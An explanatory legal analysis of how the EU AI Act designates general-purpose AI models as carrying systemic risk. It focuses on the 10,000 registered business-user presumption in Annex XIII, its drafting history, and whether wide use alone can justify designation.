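# User numbers and market reach as grounds for designating systemic-risk AI models under the EU AI Act

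## How the EU AI Act decides which general-purpose models carry systemic risk

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of work and that other companies build into their own products. Providers of these models have documentation and copyright duties. Providers of a smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short), have heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

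Most models are classified as carrying systemic risk because of the amount of computing used to train them. The European Commission can also designate a model, and the criteria it must consider include how many businesses and people use it. How far user numbers can support a designation depends on the wording of the Act's definitions and on the procedure.

### The definitions

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

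Article 3 sets no numerical threshold for when a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule does not always hold. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count, because its abilities are too narrow.

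The provider is the company or public body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. A downstream provider builds its own or another company's model into an AI system. The two are often different companies, so the people who use a model may have no account with the company that trained it.

A model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities are at least as strong as those recorded for the most advanced general-purpose models. In its guidelines, the Commission expects this threshold to rise as the best models improve, so a model could meet it at release and fall below it a couple of years later.

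Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer to whoever uses the finished product. The definition therefore mentions both reach and capabilities, and readers of the Act disagree about how closely reach depends on capabilities.

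### Two routes into the class

Under Article 51(1)(a), as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as established with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Under point (b), a model is also classified this way if the Commission decides, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of point (a). The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel that advises on enforcement of the Act. The words "or an impact" make user numbers relevant, since a model can have a large impact without being among the most capable.

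Under the first route, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, though the provider can try to prove otherwise. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the reasoning (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law). It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It also allows later thresholds to take account of the number of users a model may affect, so the first route could eventually include some measure of use.

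The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. In July 2025, the MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare local firms. In April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months and reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. Yet an internal Commission note from February had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

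The training-compute threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. That text includes the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended other parts of the Act that month but did not change Articles 51 and 52. If the Commission raises the threshold, fewer models will be classified automatically and more will depend on the Commission's own decisions.

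### How the Commission counts training compute

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines set out the interpretation the Commission will use when it enforces the Act, and they cover compute in detail.

A provider can estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Or it can work from the model's design. For many large language models the approximation is

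C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that formula a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. One of the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22, which is less than a hundredth of the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

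As a general rule, a model's training compute includes all compute that contributes to its capabilities, from the first large training run to fine-tuning. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model) if that data is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of it. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. If a developer merges existing models into a new one, the total also includes the compute used to build each of them.

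Providers need not count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, or generating synthetic data that anyone can access. They also need not count the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, which means training a model to imitate another, usually larger, one. A distilled model can acquire much of its parent's ability while its own compute total stays well under 10^25 floating-point operations. Designation is the obvious way to bring such a model into the systemic-risk class.

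The rules for later changes to a model depend on who makes them. When the original provider keeps training a model after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider must keep tracking its total training compute. This goes somewhat further than recital 111, which refers to compute used before deployment. When another company modifies the model, it becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP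 if it is not. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently come close to these thresholds.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI are dated 18 July 2025, both on the document itself and on its publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A law-firm note, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists guidelines on general-purpose AI as published on 18 July 2026, and also dates what appear to be the same guidelines to 28 April 2026. Neither date is good evidence of a new version, and "2026" is very probably a mistake for 2025. The content that Mayer Brown describes, including the 10^23 figure, is that of the 2025 text, and part of its description matches the Commission's overview page for that text, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, almost word for word.

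### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

For the second route, Annex XIII tells the Commission what it "shall take into account". Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a law firm's copy of the Annex, reproduces the official wording. In plain terms the criteria are:

- (a) how many parameters the model has;
- (b) the quality or size of its training data, for example in tokens;
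- (c) how much compute went into training, in FLOP or as indicated by other variables such as cost, time or energy use;
- (d) what kinds of input and output it handles (text, images, several at once, or special types such as biological sequences), and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind;
- (e) how it performs on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use;
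- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Annex presumes from 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- (g) how many registered end-users it has.

The first five criteria in Annex XIII describe the model, and the last two describe its uptake. The Annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", which leaves the Commission wide discretion and makes it hard for providers to predict whether their models will be designated.

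Annex XIII does not list integration into other systems as a criterion, although the idea appears twice elsewhere in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model refers to models that others can integrate into downstream systems, and the definition of systemic risk refers to spread across the value chain. The Annex XIII criteria include neither the number of products that contain a model nor the places where those products run, such as hospitals or power grids. The Commission might present such facts as evidence of reach under criterion (f), but it would have to argue for that reading.

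Some online copies of the Annex misstate its criteria. INNOQ's *Criteria for Designation of High-Impact Capabilities / Codes of Practice*, for instance, lists eight criteria as "legal text", including involvement in serious incidents and designation as critical infrastructure, neither of which is in the official Annex. It also omits the criterion on business users. Anyone relying on this page would wrongly conclude that the Act already tests for where a model is used.

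The guidelines cover compute thoroughly but designation only briefly. The passage on designation restates the Commission's power and states when duties begin. It does not explain how to count registered users or how much weight the last two criteria carry relative to the first five. In a separate Q&A, the European Commission describes the power as a way to capture models "with an impact equivalent to the most advanced models", lists the number of users among the criteria, and promises to clarify further how it will classify models.

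### From notification to the public list

Article 52 sets out the procedure (full text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this in advance, because they plan large training runs well ahead. The Commission therefore wants them to estimate their compute before the main run starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice must give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how it was estimated.

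A company's duty to notify the European Commission under Article 52 does not depend on user numbers. According to the Commission's guidelines, until a delegated act adds other benchmarks, the duty arises only when a model reaches the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP or when a company heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A company whose model stays below the threshold could therefore gain millions of European users without having to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to find the model itself or hear of it from the scientific panel.

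With its notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, to show that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model that is safe only because of mitigations still poses the risk they mitigate. The duties of a systemic-risk provider apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and continue if it rejects them. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can still designate the same model later under Annex XIII, on grounds that include its number of users.

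The Commission can designate a model in two ways. Under Article 52(1), it can designate a model that it discovers without having been notified. The Commission interprets this as a remedy for a breach, so the provider's duties run from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria. In that case, the provider need not have done anything wrong, and its duties begin when it learns of the decision.

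A provider whose model has been designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment six months after the designation at the earliest. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision. A fall in the number of users would presumably qualify. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before making a new request.

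Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend Annex XIII by delegated act, "specifying and updating the criteria". The Commission could use this power to define a registered business user or to change the presumption attached to the number of such users. The February 2026 note that made the compute threshold a priority listed "systemic-risk criteria" among the de-prioritised items, according to LexisNexis, although it was unclear whether that ruled out adoption during the year.

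## The presumption at 10,000 business users

Criterion (f) is the only one of the seven in Annex XIII that includes a number. It concerns whether a model "has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's page, the Commission must presume such an impact once the model "has been made available to" at least 10,000 "registered business users" based in the EU.

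### What the number proves

The presumption concerns "high impact on the internal market", which is different from "high-impact capabilities". A model with mediocre capabilities can still have 10,000 business users.

The presumption also has a much weaker legal effect than the compute threshold, which brings a model into the systemic-risk class without any decision by the Commission. A model that passes 10,000 business users stays outside the class until the Commission decides to designate it, and passing that number settles only one of the seven criteria. Under the Annex, the Commission "shall take into account" every criterion, so it can give reach little weight but cannot leave it out. An early commentary, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes reach more loosely, as something the Commission "may also consider".

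The Commission can still find that a model with fewer than 10,000 business users, say 6,000, has a high impact on the market, but it needs evidence. If the model has 12,000, the Commission can presume a high impact, and a provider that disagrees would probably have to show that the model has little impact despite its number of business users. The Annex does not explain what evidence would be enough.

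Criterion (g) is "the number of registered end-users". It has no threshold and no presumption, so the Commission has to argue in each case that a given number is large. The presumption therefore covers a model offered to 10,000 small firms but not a consumer chatbot with 50 million registered European users and few business customers. Criterion (g) also lacks the words "established in the Union", so the Commission could look at worldwide accounts, although the Act's definition of systemic risk still requires a significant impact on the EU market.

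### The likely source: the Digital Markets Act

The number 10,000 had appeared in the EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) a year before the AI Act negotiations reached this point. The *Digital Markets Act* puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach their customers. It covers "core platform services" such as search engines, app stores and social networks. A service counts as an important gateway, unless the company shows otherwise, if it had at least 45 million monthly active end-users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year.

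| | Digital Markets Act, Article 3(2)(b) | AI Act, Annex XIII(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Business users | 10,000, active | 10,000, registered |
| End-users | 45 million, active, also required | No number |
| Period | Last financial year | None stated |
| Presumed fact | The service is an important gateway to end-users | The model has a high impact on the internal market |
| Counting rules | An annex with a definition for each type of service | None |
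| Rebuttal | Procedure in Article 3(5) | None stated |

The Digital Markets Act also has a test of "significant impact on the internal market", but its presumption depends on a company's financial size and geographic reach, not its number of business users. The company must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and must offer the same service in at least three member states. If the AI Act's drafters borrowed from this law, they took the number from one of its tests and attached it to the language of another. A firm with 10,000 small customers and a turnover of a few million euros could then be presumed to have a market impact that the Digital Markets Act presumes only for very large companies.

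### How the figure entered the AI Act

In October 2023 the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states were negotiating over foundation models, later called general-purpose AI models. According to press reports cited in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), the Commission orally suggested two tiers at a meeting on 2 and 3 October, with basic good practice for foundation models and heavier duties, such as outside audits, for the second tier. Gulf News then reported a preliminary plan, not yet in writing, to put extra constraints on the biggest systems without overburdening start-ups. It compared the plan to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, which applies its strictest rules only to the largest platforms.

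User numbers appeared in the next version. Techzine's *AI Act takes shape*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described a tier for general-purpose AI systems with 10,000 professional customers or 45 million end-users. Their providers would have had to analyse and reduce risks and submit to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The EU could also have nominated systems below those numbers. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by a group of AI associations and three companies, attributes the idea to a report that Spain circulated before the 24 October meeting. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, at the time. According to the statement, the thresholds in that report were already limited to "registered business or retail users".

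The pair of numbers is the best evidence of a link with the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act also uses 45 million, but it has no threshold for business users. The final wording, "business users established in the Union", also matches the Digital Markets Act exactly. The link is still an inference, because the two negotiating texts that followed discuss how the AI Act should fit with the Digital Services Act but give no reason for choosing 10,000.

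Google opposed the user tier in its lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It conceded that known harms may become more likely as more people use a system. But it argued that the risk comes from harmful capabilities, that user numbers change over time, and that nobody knows them until after release. Millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks, while a few decision-makers in critical sectors could cause large-scale consequences with another. Google had an obvious interest in the outcome, since its own products were likely to pass any user threshold. It also objected that it is unclear how anyone would count a model's users when other companies deploy the model in many applications, and the final Act does not resolve this.

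The negotiators had also considered a proposal, mentioned by Techzine, to assess a model's impact by the kinds of applications that depend on it. Google opposed counting the high-risk applications that contain a model, partly because providers would then face two sets of rules and two regulators. Annex XIII includes no such criterion.

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and preferred codes of conduct. In response, the Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023). On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent member states' ambassadors a draft that gave user numbers far more force than they have today (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). A model would have carried systemic risk if it had high-impact capabilities,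 if it had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", or if the AI Office decided that it was equivalent. The draft presumed high-impact capabilities from 10^26 FLOP and significant market impact from 10,000 registered business users. A provider whose model passed either threshold would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks. The draft dropped the earlier figure of 45 million end-users, and its annex of designation criteria covered only size, training cost and benchmark performance.

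Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, dropped reach as a separate ground. It moved the 10,000 presumption into the annex, in square brackets, and added registered end-users below it. The editing was hasty, as the presumption is item "4" in a list that otherwise uses letters, and the article on classification still refers to "points a) and b)" as if the reach ground existed. The same text lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

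Those two changes may have been a trade. Fortune (2023) reported after the deal that, according to experts, only OpenAI's GPT-4 would automatically meet the lower compute threshold. At 10^26, the compute threshold would therefore probably have covered no model on the market, and most early designations would have rested on user numbers. At 10^25, it could cover at least the leading model, so the negotiators could make user numbers a matter of discretion. The December text does not confirm this or show who asked for the change. It marks its amendments against a "Commission compromise proposal", which suggests that the Commission was drafting by then, even if the user tier began with Spain.

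Recital 111 of the law, on the European Commission's page, still describes "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, a remnant of the November version.

### Who counts as a registered business user

The AI Act does not define "business user", but the Digital Markets Act defines it as a person or company acting commercially or professionally that uses a platform service to provide goods or services to end-users. That definition fits app developers who sell through an app store better than it fits users of AI models. A law firm that uses a chatbot to draft contracts is a business customer in the ordinary sense, but it probably would not count under the Digital Markets Act definition because its clients don't use the chatbot. A software company that builds the same model into a consumer product probably would count. If the Commission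 adopted this definition for AI models, it would mostly be counting downstream providers, and the totals would be much smaller than a count of all business customers. The AI Act also does not specify whether hospitals, universities and ministries are "business" users.

The number of business users also depends on whether accounts or companies are counted. A retail group with 40 EU subsidiaries, each with its own account, could be 40 business users or one. Under the EU's counting rules for gatekeepers, the group would count 40 times, because those rules count companies only where a service has no business accounts. Annex XIII has no equivalent rule. If 5,000 employees share one company subscription, the company is presumably a single business user, and would count the same under criterion (f) as a sole trader with one login.

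Cloud resale creates a larger gap. Many firms buy access to a model through a cloud platform and register with the cloud company, which may not tell the model's developer who they are. Criterion (f) does not specify with whom business users must be registered or who must have made the model available. If a developer sells its model only through one cloud platform, and 30,000 EU firms use it there, the developer could report one business user or 30,000. Other firms use products that contain the model, as when a bank uses a customer-service tool from a software supplier. These firms may not know which model they are using, and it would be hard to justify calling them registered users of it.

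Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fit the criterion worst. If a download requires no account, the model has no registered users, however many companies run it. Even when an account is required, the hosting company may not know which accounts belong to EU businesses or whether those businesses ever ran the model. Download counts are also a poor substitute for user counts, because one company may download a model once and run it for all its staff, while another's automated system downloads it hundreds of times.

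Providers also replace their models often. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its original provider keeps training remains the same model, so its successive versions would most naturally share one count. A model that the provider trains from scratch is a new one, even if it has the same brand name. Criterion (f) also has no time limit, so the words "has been made available" could cover a customer who closed its account two years ago, whereas the Digital Markets Act counts only businesses that were active during the year.

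### Available to 60,000, used by 200

A hypothetical provider has 60,000 business accounts in the EU. It already sells a large model and adds a small one that is cheaper and less capable. On launch day, the small model appears in every customer's menu. A year later, 200 accounts have used it.

If "made available to" means that customers could use the model, the provider reached 60,000 registered business users on launch day, six times the threshold. If it means that customers did use the model, the count after a year is 200, or 2% of the threshold. On a middle reading, a business counts once it has signed up for that particular model, for example by requesting access. The count would then depend on how the provider designs its sign-up process.

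The wording favours the first reading. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use, which does not require that anyone use it. The AI Act also refers to "registered" business users rather than adopting the Digital Markets Act's phrase "active business users". The first reading is also easier to apply, because a provider can check its customer list before launch. This partly answers Google's complaint that nobody knows user numbers until later.

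The purpose of the criterion supports the opposite reading. The criterion concerns a model's impact on the market "due to its reach", and a model that 200 firms have tried has hardly any reach. EU courts interpret laws by their purpose as well as their wording, so a provider could reasonably argue for counting use, or at least for treating low use as enough to rebut the presumption. The Commission would probably not designate the small model on either reading, because the criteria on size, compute and benchmarks would all count against designation. The choice of reading matters more for a model of middling ability, where reach could decide the case.

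### How well 10,000 separates one model from another

The largest providers have far more than 10,000 business customers worldwide. OpenAI announced more than one million in November 2025, and Anthropic announced more than 300,000 in September 2025. These figures are about a year old and count customers of the whole company, whereas the Annex XIII threshold applies to each model. But 10,000 is only 1% of OpenAI's total and about 3% of Anthropic's, so both companies have well over 10,000 business customers in the EU unless it makes up a tiny share of their business.

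If availability is the test, every general-purpose model that these companies offer to all their business customers meets the presumption, from the flagship to the cheapest. The number would then distinguish between companies but barely between the models each company offers. Counting actual use would separate the models better, but only the provider and its resellers have the necessary data.

At the lower end, the threshold catches companies that the October 2023 plan was meant to spare. A start-up that trained a modest general-purpose model and sold a note-taking service based on it to 12,000 European dentists and accountants would meet the presumption on any of the readings above. A developer that supplied a stronger model to 300 software companies might not meet it, even if each of those companies had thousands of customers.

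The Digital Markets Act avoids much of this problem because it never relies on 10,000 business users alone. A service must also have 45 million monthly end-users, the company must pass the tests of size and geography, and the user numbers must hold for three years before the law presumes an entrenched position. Those conditions exclude most companies with 10,000 business customers. Annex XIII uses the business-user number without them and leaves similar exclusions to the Commission's judgement.

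## Whether wide use alone can make a model systemic in law

The Commission must consider user numbers before it designates a model under Annex XIII, but this does not by itself mean that wide use is enough for designation. On a broad reading of the Act, the Commission can designate a model with ordinary capabilities if its reach is large enough. On a narrow reading, only a model with capabilities at or near the frontier can carry systemic risk, and wide reach is just a further reason to designate it.

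### The text of the Act

Article 51(1)(b), in the European Commission's online edition, covers a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". EU courts try to give every word of a provision some effect. If only models with frontier capabilities could be designated, "or an impact" would have no effect, because "capabilities" would already cover every such model.

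Recital 111 supports the broad reading, that wide use alone can make a model systemic. In the European Commission's copy, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Recital 110, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". This is weaker support, since reach could make an existing risk worse without being able to create one. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, holds that reach has a legal basis in the Act.

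The main obstacle to treating a model as systemic because of wide use alone is Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Reach matters only for a separate element, significant impact on the EU market, so a very widely used model can still fall outside the definition.

Recitals help courts interpret articles but cannot override them, so recital 111 cannot remove the capability requirement from Article 3(65). The recital also supports the broad reading less than it first appears, because the sentence that reading relies on begins "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". But the rule about recitals does not settle the dispute, because the words "or an impact" also appear in an article, and neither article outranks the other.

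The duties that follow designation fit the narrow reading better. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If a model had no such capabilities, its provider would have to assess risks that do not legally exist, and only its other duties would still require much of it.

A defender of the broad reading could answer that the condition in Article 51(1)(b) does not mention "systemic risk". The legislature may have decided to put models with an equivalent impact in the same class, whether or not they meet the definition of systemic risk. This explains the classification but not the rules on reassessment. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that requests reassessment must give reasons why its model no longer presents systemic risks, so the definition would therefore matter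 at that stage.

### An impact equivalent to what?

Another problem is that Article 51(1)(b) requires an impact equivalent to "those set out in point (a)", but point (a) mentions only capabilities. Read literally, the provision therefore gives no impact to compare with.

The word "impact" seems to be left over from the November 2023 draft, which made reach a separate ground for classification. The negotiators deleted that ground, which supports the narrow reading. But they kept "or an impact" in the final law, so they may only have meant to replace automatic classification with a decision by the Commission.

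Recital 111 refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains that training compute above 10^25 FLOP suggests a model could significantly affect the EU market, through its reach or through harm. On that explanation, the threshold is a proxy for impact as well as capability, so a model below it would qualify if it had the impact expected of models above it.

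This still leaves open how large the impact must be. The same FAQ compares a candidate's impact with that of "the most advanced models", without specifying which ones or how to measure it. Some models above the threshold have few users. The Commission could designate almost any commercial model if matching the least-used of these were enough, but hardly any if a model had to match the world's most popular chatbot.

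### The argument that reach is not enough

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the most detailed case for the narrow reading in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, although they think the law should be different. They argue that Article 51 cannot be read alone, because it would then cover any model among the most advanced, even one that posed no systemic risk because, for example, its safeguards were nearly perfect. (The Commission would not accept that example, because it disregards safeguards when it classifies a model.) They conclude that a model qualifies only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

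A designation would then have to identify a risk that is significant, specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain. A user count could help show that a risk is significant and able to spread, but not that it is specific to those capabilities. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria in Annex XIII cover more than compute, but consider them tied to the same definition of systemic risk. They say little about what the words "or an impact" would then add to Article 51(1)(b).

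Much depends on the word "specific", and Hacker and colleagues consider what it could mean:

- **A type of risk that only the most advanced models pose.** This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **A level of risk that is significantly higher in the most advanced models.** An older model might give a would-be bioweapons maker a little help and a frontier model a great deal. The risk from the frontier model would then count.
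- **A risk from any capability that advanced models have, even if ordinary models share it.** Producing text would be enough, so false or discriminatory output from an ordinary model could count.

They would prefer the last meaning but conclude that the middle one prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely and how severe a harm is, which implies that risk comes in degrees. Article 51 also ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if every text generator had them. Under the middle meaning, a risk that is about the same in ordinary and advanced models is not systemic, however large it is.

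They also rely on recital 110, because it describes risk as increasing with capabilities. But the same sentence mentions reach, so the recital supports the view that risk increases with both.

Their examples show how hard it is to exclude reach as a factor. They conclude that discrimination at scale is a systemic risk under the Act, even though the research they review is mixed on whether bias grows with model size. They reason partly that the most advanced models are used for more purposes and people trust them more. But if the discrimination is serious because of wide deployment, an ordinary model deployed as widely could do the same damage, and the risk would not be specific to advanced models.

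False statements are harder to fit into the definition, because better models tend to make fewer of them. The paper cites a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but GPT-4's lower rate still matters for the legal argument, because if the more capable model errs less often, its greater capability is not what creates the risk. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow counterargument, that advanced models make false statements more convincing.

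They propose dropping the restriction to the most advanced models. The Act would then define systemic risk by the harm a model can do, and specify separately which providers have the duties of Article 55. Compute, benchmark results, release date or company size could limit which providers have those duties. This would also address what they call the "moving target problem", in which a model can stop counting as systemic because newer models overtake it, even if people use it exactly as before.

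### Other legal commentary

Other commentators also tend to put capabilities first. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) treats all the Annex XIII criteria, including user numbers, as ways of determining whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 gives this reading some support by allowing the tools for assessing capabilities to take account of how many users a model may affect. But popularity is weak evidence of capability, since people also choose a model because it is free or came with their phone. The reading is also hard to reconcile with criterion (f), which concerns market impact rather than capability. Nor is Carey's article a safe guide to the numbers, because it gives a figure of 1,000,000 registered end-users that does not appear in the Act.

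Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law-firm summary of the Commission's guidelines, describes providers as able to contest a designation by showing that their model lacks high-impact capabilities. If that is right, the provider of a model without those capabilities could overturn any designation based on reach. The guidelines are less clear, because they set out that argument for providers contesting the compute presumption but do not mention it in their passage on designated models.

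Before the Act became law, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) listed the alignment of systemic risks with highly capable models among the challenges facing the political agreement.

### The Commission's own position

The European Commission has claimed a power to act on the basis of a model's reach. Its question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* states that some models below the threshold "may also pose systemic risks, for example through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools or helps it carry out longer tasks. The document also says that a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the internal market "for other reasons".

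This is the broad reading, but the Commission does little to justify it. It cites Article 3(65) to support its claim that systemic risks can come from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Article 3(65) does not include that second category. The phrase about equivalent impact comes from Article 51(1)(b), and the dispute is over whether that provision can widen the definition in Article 3(65).

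An earlier version, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), makes the same statement about reach as a source of systemic risk. It also gives "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of such risk. The later version keeps the examples of biological and chemical weapons and loss of control over autonomous models, but omits this one, in which the number of users matters most.

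In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a provider can show its model presents no systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. Applied generally, this reasoning would rule out designating a model for its reach alone. Yet the same guidelines allow the Commission to designate a model under Annex XIII even after accepting this argument from its provider. The two passages are consistent if the Commission means that it could designate the model for its impact, or if it means only that the model's capabilities might later prove greater than they seemed.

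In more recent answers on its AI Act help site, the European Commission repeats that models may present systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. It says autonomy and tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, but does not mention reach there. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Out-Law, a publication of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the AI Office can designate models "based on capabilities". Neither statement excludes reach as a ground, but both emphasise other factors. The Q&A remains the best evidence that the Commission believes it can act on reach, although that view would not bind a court.

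### One ordinary model with 30 million users

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The model scores well below the leading models on every benchmark. It is free and comes installed on a popular brand of phone, and 30 million people in the EU, about one in 15, have registered to use it. It has 4,000 registered business users, too few to trigger the presumption in Annex XIII(f).

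On the broad reading, the Commission could designate this model. It would use the 30 million accounts as evidence under criterion (g), show that the model has a significant impact on the EU market, and compare that impact with that of frontier models. It would also have to explain why the model's weak results on size, compute and benchmarks do not outweigh its reach. The designation would be easier to defend if the Commission could point to a particular harm as well as the large number of accounts.

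Wide use alone could turn a model's errors in medical advice from a few individual accidents into a public-health problem. If each user asks ten health questions a year and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a model with 30 million users gives 3,000 dangerous answers a year, while a model with 30,000 users gives three.

On the narrow reading, the designation fails. Suppose a frontier model with the same 30 million users gives a dangerous answer only once in a million times, or 300 times a year. The ordinary model is then ten times as harmful, so the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The designation would still fail with 300 million users.

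The two readings lead to the same result for a model close to the frontier, because the Commission could argue that its capabilities are equivalent and cite its reach as further support. The dispute therefore matters mainly for widely used models with unremarkable capabilities, and the Commission can avoid it by including evidence of capability in any designation.

### What a court or a delegated act could settle

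If the Commission designated the phone model, its provider could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. EU judges usually defer somewhat to the Commission on complex technical assessments, such as comparing benchmark results, but decide for themselves what the law means. They would have to decide whether the definition in Article 3(65) limits Article 51(1)(b), or whether an equivalent impact is enough without high-impact capabilities. If it is enough, they would also have to decide which models to compare the phone model with, and whether having 30 million users proves an impact or the Commission must also show likely harm.

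The result is hard to predict because the narrow reading gives little effect to the words "or an impact", while the broad reading gives little effect to "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The Commission would probably find a designation based on user numbers alone the hardest to defend.

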